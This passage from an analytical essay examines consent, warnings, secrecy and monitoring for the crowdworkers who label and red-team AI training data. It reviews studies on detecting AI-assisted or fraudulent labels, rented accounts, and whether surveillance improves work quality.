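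Part of the gap comes from the kind of work the workers did. Almost all the psychology papers studied people's behaviour, while about 70 per cent of the conference papers asked workers to evaluate something, often a model's output. But among papers that studied behaviour, 74 per cent in psychology mentioned consent, against 45 per cent at NeurIPS and 23 per cent in the Springer AI journals.

In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist that includes questions for authors about ethics review and hourly pay. The share of papers disclosing pay rose from 12 to 54 per cent in a year, while the share disclosing ethics review rose only from 18 to 19 per cent. Disclosure of consent, which was not among the checklist's three questions on crowdwork, rose from three of 34 papers to eight of 48. The questions on pay and ethics review may have had such different effects because authors can look up what they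 paid after a study is over, but by then it is too late to ask a board for approval.

### Warnings about disturbing work

Consent has the most immediate consequences when the material can hurt the person who reads it. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design crowdsourced tasks with sensitive content such as hate speech, harassment and violence. Sixteen worked in industry and seven at universities, and all but one were in the United States. Nine had designed adversarial prompting tasks, a form of red-teaming. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, each described a real task, including what they had disclosed and why. The researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

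The designers had no common standard. One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen it all on the internet, while another went through the material with colleagues to decide how much was too much. One hinted at the content with keywords such as "toxicity", another mentioned that some material "might be sensitive", and a third warned workers that the task could cause fear and depression. Several worked at companies with written guidelines, but one of these designers said that nobody would face consequences for ignoring the guidelines. The university researchers did have to go to a review board, which had classed their work as exempt in every case.

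Workers often had to give something up to withdraw. One designer told workers they could leave midway without any negative effect, but also that they would lose the pay for the task if they did. Another noticed that the platform's feedback form appeared only at the end, so people who quit because the material upset them had no way to report it. A third got around this by making a feedback box pop up when someone tried to leave.

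Many of the designers thought that warnings affected the quality of the data, but they disagreed about whether the effect was good or bad. One had seen more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly. Others worried that a warning would prime workers to find what it mentioned, or would drive away those whose reactions they most wanted. One had deliberately not limited recruitment to workers who had opted in to sensitive tasks, in order to include people who were still sensitive to the material.

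Warnings could distort the data if they lead sensitive workers to drop out. Suppose 30 of 100 workers would label a message harmful, and a warning leads 15 of those 30 to skip the task. The share who call it harmful falls from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent (15 of 85), although no one has changed their mind. A developer who counts the people who decline can at least estimate this bias. The study can't show how large the bias is in practice, because it relies on designers' accounts of their own work and did not compare labels collected with and without warnings.

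Workers seem to want more detail. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, a follow-up study, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and three platform representatives. The sessions were one-on-one, partly so that workers could speak freely about the people who commission their tasks. Workers valued clear, specific warnings that let them decide for themselves, while designers feared that too much detail would put people off. If the designers are right, some workers are now doing tasks they would refuse if they knew more about them.

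### Secrecy agreements and unnamed clients

A content warning doesn't help a worker who objects to the client. Dias reports that platforms commonly leave out the client's name and often make workers sign a secrecy agreement when they accept a task. She cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's finding that Appen, one of the largest platforms, supplied a secret US military unit called Big Safari. Gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the unit. Nobody gave them the chance to refuse, though some might have agreed if asked.

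The companies that buy this work are no more open. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. For *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva had to use public sources to identify at least 30 companies that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

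Clients have a real reason for secrecy, since the tasks they commission can reveal what they are building. Google reportedly cut ties with Scale in 2025 so that Meta, Scale's new part-owner, could not learn about its strategy and priorities. Naming a client to hundreds of thousands of freelancers would be almost the same as telling its competitors. A platform could still describe the type of client, for example "defence" or "consumer chatbot", which would give workers much of what they need to decide whether to take the work.

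Secrecy agreements also limit what workers can tell each other. Appen's terms forbid workers to discuss confidential information in groups or chats outside its own channels. Workers go to unofficial groups for support and help with instructions, and Dias joined these groups to do her reporting. Several designers interviewed for *Locating Risk* said their reputations depended on what workers wrote about them on Reddit and similar sites. Workers who can't describe a task can't warn others about it, which leaves the others less informed.

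Speaking up can also put workers' jobs at risk. Silva cites reports that GlobalLogic, a contractor, fired people working on Google's Gemini models after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. Another platform that Google used made workers waive their right to collective legal action. Amazon recommends data-work vendors to its cloud customers and checks whether the vendors' staff have signed secrecy agreements, but Silva found no sign that it checks their working conditions.

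### When people know they are training an AI

Designers who withhold information to protect their data assume that people would answer differently if they knew more. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis tested a version of that assumption in five experiments with the ultimatum game (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*). One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down low ones.

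Participants played as responders against human and AI proposers, and the researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make offers. Those participants changed their behaviour to teach the AI to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from it. When the researchers later invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would not train anything this time, people who had trained the AI before kept to their new behaviour.

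*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two such experiments in more detail. In each of 24 rounds, participants accepted or rejected an offer of $1 to $6 out of $10. Their bonus was 5 per cent of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an unfair offer ($3 or less) cost them at most 15 cents. In the first experiment, 110 people were told that they were training an AI they would face in a later session. They rejected more unfair offers than the 103 people in the control group (p = 0.01), while the two groups responded similarly to fair offers. The second experiment added a group who were told that only other people would face the AI. They also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, at about the same rate as people who would face the AI themselves.

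These two results are harder to interpret because, in every round, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam with a note that the offer would be used to train AI, while the control groups saw neither. The researchers meant this as a reminder, but a picture of a camera may also make people feel watched, which could explain some of the difference.

The same team then tested whether people think strategically when they train an AI (*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025). In three experiments, some participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. A strategic participant would accept low offers, both to take the money now and to teach the AI to accept low offers too. Participants rejected unfair offers instead, which the researchers attributed to intuition. The effect has appeared repeatedly, but only in the ultimatum game,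 and no other team seems to have replicated it.

The experiments differ from paid labelling. Outlier's workers already know that they are training AI, so a platform that told them more would be adding the client's name, the purpose or the risks. None of the experiments tested how such details affect preference labels, but even small shifts could matter. If 60 of 100 people preferred answer A, and learning the client's name led five of them to choose B instead, the split would become 55 to 45 and the reward gap would fall by about half, from 0.41 to 0.20.

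Whether such a shift makes the label less useful depends on what the developer wanted to know. Treiman and colleagues see a problem for any AI meant to learn people's unbiased preferences, since their participants no longer chose as they normally would. But a person who rejects a $2 offer because an AI is learning from her is giving an opinion on how AI should behave. That opinion distorts the label if workers are there to predict what users will like, but it may be closer to what the developer needs than her everyday choice if they are there to represent the public, as in one of the roles Coyne describes.

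Whether telling workers more changes their answers also depends on what they are told. A worker who learns how long the platform keeps her passport scan has no obvious reason to prefer one answer to another, although she may become more guarded in general. If she learns that the client is a military contractor, she has a reason to change her answers, but she might also need to know this before agreeing to the work. Psychologists who face this conflict sometimes ask participants to agree in advance to hear the full purpose only afterwards, and then let them withdraw their data. A platform could do the same, as long as it told workers the purpose and let them withdraw before their labels went into training, while deletion still has an effect. It could also measure how much disclosure changes answers by naming the client to a random half of its workers and comparing the two sets of labels. If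 it did so as research, Kaushik and colleagues would count those workers as human subjects.

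## Does tracking catch careless, automated or fraudulent labels?

Scale AI says it verifies and monitors workers partly to prevent fraud. Futurism, a technology news site, summarises internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained about a Scale programme meant to supply experts to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors to the programme submitted large amounts of what the documents call "spam" (gibberish, false information and reasoning taken from a GPT model), and many of them were still paid.

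Bad work is expensive even in a small project. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers hired 41 crowdworkers to judge what "they" meant in a set of sentences, and had to discard the work of 23. Since they paid all 41, 100 usable judgments cost $93.33 instead of $40.98.

Preference labels make the problem worse because they contain so little to inspect. A click on "response 2 is slightly better" looks the same whether the worker spent ten minutes on it or none, whereas a page of gibberish is obvious. The platform can tell the difference only from how she worked or from a pattern across many labels, and by the time a pattern appears, it has already paid for them. A platform that watches the work can step in after one session. Honest workers also benefit, because a client that stops trusting a platform's labels will take its projects elsewhere.

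Tracking has to detect several problems. Some workers click without reading. Others have a chatbot write or choose their answers, run software that does the whole task, or work under someone else's account. People may also submit false labels on purpose to change how a model behaves. The rarer cheating is, the more honest workers a detector will flag for each cheat it catches.

### How many workers use AI?

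The best-known early estimate of AI use by crowdworkers dates from June 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on older human summaries and ChatGPT summaries, then ran it on the 46 new ones. It classed 33 to 46 per cent as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. The researchers also logged keystrokes as a check, and the classifier correctly classed as human all five summaries that workers had typed entirely by hand. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), by the same team and others, repeated the task with 161 workers on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and again put the share at about a third.

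More recent estimates for Prolific are much lower. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* covers 928 participants in three studies from May to July 2025. A script flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers then checked each flagged case by hand. About 9 per cent of participants appeared to have submitted text they had not typed. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones that summer and suspected 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on MTurk of using AI.

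This doesn't necessarily mean that Prolific's workers became more honest. They have more reason to use a chatbot to summarise a medical abstract, which is tedious and which chatbots do well, than to give a one-sentence opinion about drones. Xu and Malkin also used a fairly strict definition, counting people who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, pasted once for every open question, or admitted using AI. Their consent form told participants that the study would record their typing, which may have put some off. Counting any copying or pasting gives much higher figures, up to 45 per cent in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025).

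Asking workers whether they used AI isn't reliable either. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants said they used AI for open questions, but none of the 150 participants in Xu and Malkin's surveys admitted using it. In an experiment for *Prevalence and Prevention*, only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the strictest tests admitted using AI.

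None of these studies measured AI use on preference labels. They all relied on written answers, but a worker who only has to click can ask a chatbot which response is better without pasting anything back. This may not break any rules, since projects such as *Skywork-Reward-V2* let annotators consult AI models.

AI help can also look like good work. The people flagged in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. In *Prevalence and Prevention*, the summaries classed as AI-written kept 40 per cent of the essential keywords, against 31 per cent for the human ones, but they resembled one another more. A developer who pays for a human preference and gets a chatbot's has wasted most of the money. If many workers consult the same chatbot, their errors also no longer cancel out.

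### Software that does the whole task

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. The agent takes on an invented person's age, income and education, and remembers its earlier answers. Running on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, it passed 99.8 per cent of attention checks in 6,000 trials. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing, so tracking these behaviours alone may not expose such an agent.

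Researchers disagree about how common agents are. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, detected agents in 11 to 16 per cent of responses on MTurk and at most 1 per cent on any other platform. The detected responses looked more like old-fashioned scripts than AI. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that on seven platforms, between 6 and 41 per cent of participants failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4 per cent of humans tested in person. Part of that gap may come from careless people who fail the tests because they don't read them, as people probably read more carefully with a researcher in the room.

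Prolific has a stake in the lower figure. It funded the study of ten platforms and supplied the detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool. Even if the trial results are accurate, the false-positive rate could still be up to about 2.4 per cent, because the trial included only 124 surveys completed by humans.

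In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make the best argument for keeping records over time. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company. They argue that passing one survey is much easier than keeping an account believable over time, because a platform can compare the account's device and behaviour across many tasks and with other accounts. That seems right, though they give no error rates. It also supports using a persistent code and a device record more than it supports a passport scan. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, lists "bank-grade ID verification" among its defences, but none of these studies measures the effect of the identity check separately.

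### Rented and stolen accounts

Outlier pays more for work in Europe and the United States than in poorer countries, so a European account is worth money. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how account owners let a "tasker" abroad do the work for a share of the pay. When the reporters posed as an owner offering 40 per cent, one Kenyan tasker replied that a Canadian owner was giving him half.

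Brokers also trade in accounts. One claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work, and asked the reporters, who were posing as a Spanish man, for his phone number and identity details. The reporters stopped when Outlier requested a photo of the ID. Another broker took $100 for an account, demanded $50 more and never delivered it. Such sellers have reason to exaggerate, so the number of traded accounts in use is unknown. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, which relays a Business Insider investigation, reports that at least 100 Facebook groups offer real or fake accounts.

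A document check at sign-up stops people who have no suitable document or who try to reuse one to open another account, but it doesn't stop someone from signing up honestly and then giving another person the password. Repeated face checks make renting out an account more awkward because the owner has to be available whenever the platform asks, though an owner who takes half the earnings has good reason to do so.

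Outlier seems to catch some fraud. A Kenyan who said he managed a team of taskers complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts, and he couldn't work out how it had identified them. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it combines identity verification with "real-time behavioral signals". Neither the signal that led to the blocks nor the number of honest workers blocked by the same system is public.

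How much account trading harms the labels depends on the task. If a Kenyan mathematician marks a proof correctly on an Italian's account, the developer still gets a good label, though not from the account holder. The damage is greater when a project wants Italian speakers or Canadian opinions, or when the material is confidential. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman describes finding MTurk worker IDs for sale on Facebook and says that what looks like a bot is often a person in another country with little English. Paying the same rate everywhere would remove much of the motive for renting accounts without collecting any data.

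### What behavioural traces can predict

Judging work by how someone did it goes back at least to Rzeszotarski and Kittur's *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011). Their script recorded MTurk workers' clicks, keypresses, scrolling, mouse movements and pauses. From each log they calculated features such as the total time, the delay before typing, the number of pastes and the variety of characters typed. They scored the finished work separately, then trained a decision tree (a sequence of simple tests on the features) to predict the score from the log alone.

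In one task, workers ticked the nouns in lists of 40 words. A decision tree predicted with 83 per cent accuracy whether a submission would be at least 80 per cent correct. In another task, workers tagged images, and two raters judged 17 of the 114 submissions to be cheating. A tree that used only the variety of characters and the total time classified 93 per cent of the submissions correctly.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because calling everyone honest would have been right 85 per cent of the time. That would have made 17 errors, and the tree made about 8. Passing every noun list would have been right only 63 per cent of the time, so the traces added more for the noun lists. But 21 people produced all 185 lists, so the tree may partly have learned to recognise individuals.

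The third task, reading a passage and answering questions, is probably the closest to comparing two long answers. On that task, the correlation between the scores predicted from the traces and the actual scores was only 0.26, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018) later applied the approach to judgments of search results and used the predictions to decide how to combine workers' labels.

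Chatbots have since changed what some traces mean. In the 2011 reading task, pasting was a sign of good work, because workers who did well had often pasted a phrase from the passage. In Xu and Malkin's study, pasting text from elsewhere was the best sign of AI use, and several traditional measures failed. Suspected AI users clicked about as often as everyone else. They took longer, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). A rule based on switching browser tabs was right 79.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.9 per cent for assuming that nobody used AI. All of these comparisons treat the pasting rule and workers' own admissions as the truth, since nobody knew for certain who had used AI.

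A platform can record pasting without recording much else. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to log whether people type or paste, but never sensitive content. Not recording the pasted text loses some evidence. One of Xu and Malkin's participants, for example, pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT" along with an answer and then deleted them. Still, most of what Xu and Malkin's rules caught could be detected without reading what people wrote, and none of it required replaying whole sessions, as noyb alleges happens on Outlier.

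### When a quick answer is a strong one

Timing can also add information to an honest label. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology. As a worker compares answers A and B, her leaning S starts at zero and changes with time t:

S(t) = (rA − rB) × t + random noise

She chooses A when S reaches ½ and B when it reaches −½. If d is the reward gap, rA − rB, the chance that she chooses A is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, and her average decision time is tanh(d/2) / (2d). She decides faster, on average, when the gap is larger in either direction.

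Response times could help show whether a 60/40 split reflects weak preferences or strong disagreement. If all 100 workers have only a weak preference, with a gap of 0.41, the average decision takes about 0.25 units of time. If 60 strongly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, each with a gap of 5, the split is still 60/40, but the average falls to 0.10. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) use this relationship between preference strength and response time to learn preferences from fewer comparisons.

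The model covers only the time spent deciding, though, and workers spend much of a real comparison reading. A filter that removes fast workers as careless would also remove honest people with strong views, while a developer who treats fast answers as strong preferences would give careless clicks extra weight. Time limits like Outlier's make response times even harder to interpret.

### Checks that need only the labels

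Gold questions catch careless clicking without any record of how people work. If workers have to get at least eight of ten two-way gold comparisons right, someone who clicks at random passes about 5 per cent of the time, and a careful worker who is right nine times in ten passes 93 per cent of the time. Even this check therefore wrongly fails 7 per cent of careful workers.

Test questions need clear answers, so they can't test everything. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its test questions from items on which people had agreed strongly. A worker can pass those and still do badly on harder items. Chatbots usually pass too, though workers who use them may still fail. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67 per cent of suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, against 91 per cent of the others. Those who got it wrong may have used a chatbot for the written answers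 and clicked through the rest.

A platform can also show the same comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed. A worker who always picks the left-hand answer will contradict herself every time, and one who clicks at random will agree with herself half the time. But an honest worker who leans 60/40 towards A agrees with herself only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which is barely distinguishable from guessing. At 90/10 the figure is 82 per cent, so repeats are useful only where the worker has a clear preference.

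When several people label the same item, comparing their labels is a natural check, but it can favour anyone who copies a chatbot. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), AI labels agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while labels from 165 crowdworkers agreed with the coders less.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tested agreement checks on real preference labels for 10,461 comparisons. They replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. They then measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen honest worker above a randomly chosen cheat; chance would give 0.5. Plain agreement scored 0.65, the Dawid-Skene model 0.68 and their own method 0.85.

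Their method has an AI model answer the same comparisons as the workers, then groups the comparisons by the model's choice. Within each group, it measures how often a worker agrees with a colleague on the same comparison, and subtracts how often her answer to one comparison matches the colleague's answer to a different one. A worker who copies the model gives much the same answer throughout a group, so the two rates are about equal and she scores near zero. Workers who have read the answers they are comparing tend to agree for reasons that the model's choice doesn't capture, so they score higher.

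The method needs only labels, worker codes and some queries to a model. The simulated cheats were simple, though, and the method loses its advantage when each cheat uses a different model. Some real workers also scored below the average cheat. A careful worker with unusual tastes would probably score badly too, because the method still rewards agreement with other workers.

### Flagging honest workers

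Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers cheat, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest workers. It flags 90 cheats and 45 honest workers, so a third of the people it flags are honest. Removing all 135 cuts the share of cheats from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent (10 of 865). This helps the developer, but each of the 45 honest workers may lose an account or a week's pay.

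If only 10 of the 1,000 cheat, the same detector flags nine cheats and about 50 honest workers, so 85 per cent of its flags are wrong. A lower false-positive rate helps a lot. Prolific reports a rate of 0.6 per cent for its check on AI-written answers. At that rate, the detector in the first example would flag 95 workers, about five of them honest.

Frequent checks bring the problem back. If each check has a 0.6 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest worker, and the errors are independent, an honest worker who goes through 50 checks has a 26 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Scale's minute-by-minute screen images could mean far more than 50 checks.

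Wrongly flagging honest workers biases the labels only if it happens more often to people with different preferences. Suppose 200 of the 900 honest workers draft their answers in another language and paste in a translation, and the detector flags 30 of them and 15 of the other 700. If 30 per cent of the translators prefer answer A, against 60 per cent of the others, removing these 45 workers raises A's share among honest workers from 53.3 to 54.0 per cent, which hardly matters. But if repeated checks eventually remove half the translators and nobody else, A's share rises to 56.3 per cent and the reward gap almost doubles, from 0.13 to 0.25.

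The evidence that errors fall on particular groups is mostly indirect. Rzeszotarski and Kittur cite earlier work that used similar logs to predict age and cognitive impairment and to detect gender differences in problem solving. If logs vary that much between groups, a detector could easily flag an older or disabled worker's normal behaviour as suspicious. Removing workers who use AI would also change the age mix of the workforce, even if the detector made no mistakes. *Prevalence and Prevention* found that the estimated probability of AI use fell by 0.18 percentage points with each year of age, or about 7 points over 40 years.

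Workers who protect their privacy may be especially likely to be flagged by mistake. Rzeszotarski and Kittur had to drop 15 of 200 noun submissions because the browser sent no log, and they note that script-blocking extensions prevent logging altogether. Xu and Malkin treated missing keystroke data as a sign that participants might have tampered with the survey page. They may have been right, but the data could also be missing because a worker blocks trackers on every website.

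The direct test would be to run the detector on work from people known to be honest and compare its error rates across groups. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding* did the first part by testing people in person. Platforms could compare the groups, since they already know their workers' ages and languages.

### Preventing bad work without detecting it

Requesters can sometimes change how people work without recording anything. In *Prevalence and Prevention*, 720 workers did the summary task under different conditions. Asking them directly not to use AI and showing the text as an image cut estimated AI use from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. A vaguer request to use their own words had almost no effect. However, summaries by workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the essential keywords.

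Blocking paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, their estimate of AI use fell to at least 27.5 per cent, but 29.4 per cent of responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. It also removed the trace they relied on most. (Monitoring may itself change how hard people work, which is a different question from whether it catches anyone.)

### Matching the data to the threat

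The table lists the data that seem most useful against each problem. The entries on accounts are inferred from how the checks work, because no one has published a test of them on a labelling platform.

| Problem | Most useful data | Data that add little |
|---|---|---|
| Careless clicking | Gold questions and repeated items, with timing as a supplement | Identity documents and face scans |
| Text written by AI | A record of typing and pasting | Click counts and total time |
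| Choices copied from AI | Labels compared with an AI model's own answers | Pasting records and ordinary agreement checks |
| Fully automated accounts | Device and behaviour records over many tasks | Single attention checks |
| One person with many accounts | Identity documents | Gold questions |
| A rented account | Repeated face checks and device records | A document check at sign-up |

The table omits screen images and eye tracking because none of these studies tested them. A record of pasting would miss a worker who clicks whatever a chatbot recommends. A screen image could catch this, unless the worker consults the chatbot on her phone.

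## Do people label better when they are watched?

Even a recording that nobody reviews could improve labels if it makes workers read more carefully. Invisible Technologies seems to hope its eye tracking will do this. No published experiment seems to have varied monitoring while people compared AI answers or red-teamed a model. The evidence comes from other work, such as answering calls, filling in web forms and photographing grassland in Kenya. On average, monitoring has made no measurable difference to how well people do these jobs, though the effect varies a good deal.

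### The average effect

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 samples from studies published between 1986 and 2022. Some studies compared monitored people with unmonitored ones, and others relied on employees' reports of how much their employer monitored them.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
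|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.11 means that the monitored group's average stress is about 0.2 standard deviations higher. The top of the interval for performance, 0.03, would be a gain of only 0.06 standard deviations. Siegel and colleagues had publicly registered a prediction that monitoring would improve performance, partly because a 2019 meta-analysis by Backhaus had found that it does, so they weren't looking for a null result. They also analyzed the quantity and quality of work separately, and both correlations were −0.01. The interval for quality is wider (−0.12 to 0.10), so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

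*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. The final version, published in 2022, covers 94 samples and 23,461 people. It too found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and it found that monitoring raises stress. The two teams reviewed much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent findings would be.

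The result for counterproductive behaviour, which includes loafing and wasting an employer's resources, is the hardest to interpret. Only one of the studies of it took place in a laboratory, and the data came from employees' reports about themselves or their co-workers. Employers may also monitor more where people misbehave more.

Monitoring could still matter in some settings even if its average effect is zero. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true effect on performance varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10, so correlations anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2 would be unsurprising. *The Invisible Eye?*, for example, reports that employees whose performance was assessed at shorter intervals handled calls better, though this finding is correlational, not experimental. The pooled studies are also varied. Half date from 2009 or earlier, and in one, students put wooden pegs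 in a box for five minutes.

### Deterring shirking

The usual argument for monitoring starts from the fact that a worker knows how hard she is trying and the requester does not. She gains by skimming if the time it saves is worth more than p × L, where p is the chance of getting caught and L is what she would then lose. Monitoring is supposed to deter skimming by raising p. If skimming saves $2 of her time and getting caught costs her $200 of future work, she loses on average once p exceeds 1 per cent.

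Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, tested this on an online gig platform. They hired workers to enter information into the contact forms of various websites and offered a bonus for phoning the sites' owners. The researchers secretly owned the websites and phone numbers, so they could see who had skipped a form or claimed a bonus for a call they never made. Telling workers that they might be monitored reduced this misconduct. The effect was more robust for the phone calls, where the threat was fairly believable, than for the forms, where it was not.

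This is good evidence that the threat of monitoring can deter cheating in short online jobs. But it is easier to verify that a phone call happened than that a worker read a whole chatbot answer, because a worker who reads only half has the same page open. Taking a screenshot every minute raises the chance of catching workers who watch videos during paid time, but hardly changes the chance of catching those who skim.

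### Losing trust and responsibility

Monitoring can also reduce the effort people would have made willingly. The best-known demonstration is Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), a laboratory game for pairs of students. One student had 120 points and could give any number to the other, who received two points for each point given. The recipient could first impose a minimum gift or leave the amount open. When the available minimum was 10 points, students gave 17.5 on average if the recipient imposed it and 23.0 if not. When it was 20 points, imposing it no longer clearly reduced the gifts.

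Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the game with the lower minimums and 476 participants. Some people again gave less when controlled, but usually not by enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum. So the loss of goodwill seems real, and whether it outweighs the gain depends on how much the control guarantees. A screen recorder guarantees rather little, mainly that the worker is at her computer with the right page open. It can't make her check a citation or reread an answer that seemed fine.

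Burbano and Chiles found that telling workers about monitoring reduced misconduct. A message about the employer's ethics code or its social and environmental commitments also reduced misconduct when nobody mentioned monitoring, but it made little further difference once workers had been told about monitoring. Workers who expected monitoring also felt less trusted, and the researchers think this is why the message had little effect on them, though they call the evidence suggestive.

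Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, propose a different mechanism: people who are watched feel less responsible for their own conduct. In a survey of just over 100 American employees, those who were monitored were more likely to report things like stealing equipment or working slowly on purpose. The survey has the same problem as the others, since employers may monitor people because they break rules. The team therefore gave about 200 other employees tasks on which they could cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more, though the effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated.

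The two experiments had opposite results, and neither explains the other's. The results may differ because Burbano and Chiles threatened to check the very thing people were cheating on, whereas people under general surveillance may be unsure what anyone would notice.

How a manager explains monitoring may matter more than the monitoring. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025) reports a randomised trial in an online labour market that found no significant average effect of surveillance on performance. Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* gives the details. The 434 workers came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and all began under surveillance. Among less productive workers, those who had to keep the monitoring software, and were not told this was because of their performance,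 produced about 17 per cent less than those allowed to switch it off. Among more productive workers, those allowed to switch it off, also without being told why, produced about 17 per cent less than those who stayed under surveillance. If Outlier repeats its face checks without explanation, as some workers complain, giving the reason might be an easy improvement.

### Effort moves to what is watched

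Labelling has several parts, and a platform can observe some of them much more easily than others. The economists Holmström and Milgrom argued in 1991 that rewarding the measurable parts of a job can draw effort away from the rest. In a simple version, a worker divides her effort between visible activity, a, and careful judgment, j. Each unit of activity earns her w, and each unit of judgment is worth m to her, perhaps because she takes pride in it. Her effort costs her

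a²/2 + j²/2 + k × a × j

where k, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two compete for her time and attention. She adds effort of each kind until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives

j = (m − kw) / (1 − k²)

If m = 1, k = 0.5 and w = 1, the worker puts 0.67 units of effort into activity and the same into judgment. If monitoring raises w to 1.5, her activity doubles to 1.33 and her judgment halves to 0.33, yet the platform's dashboard shows a big improvement. But if k = 0, raising w leaves her judgment unchanged, so the argument depends on whether the two kinds of effort compete.

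A field experiment in northern Kenya comes closest to testing whether monitoring improves work like labelling. *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) studied 113 herders who photographed rangeland with a phone and recorded whether each picture contained grass, trees or bushes. They earned 5 to 40 cents per submission, for up to ten a day. After 43 days, supervisors began phoning two groups of 34 workers each every five days, and did not call the other 45. They told workers in one group only how many of their submissions had arrived and how many they had marked as containing grass. They also told workers in the other group how many of their photographs were poor and which grass classifications the supervisor disagreed with. Pay and the system for collecting data stayed the same.

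The second kind of call cut the share of blurred or badly angled photographs by more than 70 per cent relative to its average. Problems the supervisor never mentioned, such as backlighting, fell too, by about 4 percentage points. Fewer workers quit, and the number of submissions did not change significantly.

That result is better than the multi-part argument might suggest, but workers in this job had little reason to trade one kind of effort for another. Paid photographs had to be an hour apart, so nobody had to rush one to fit in another. Outlier's time limits of around twenty minutes create the opposite situation. Jensen and colleagues also cite Lu (2012), who found that closer monitoring of some aspects of quality in nursing homes made others worse.

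The calls did not improve the grass classifications, the part of the job most like labelling. Overall, about 61 per cent of the classifications matched the majority view of reviewers on MTurk. Those reviewers often disagreed with one another and saw only a photograph, while the herder had stood on the land, so some of the supervisor's corrections were probably wrong. Accuracy rose among workers who said the calls helped them do their job, but those workers may have differed from the rest in other ways.

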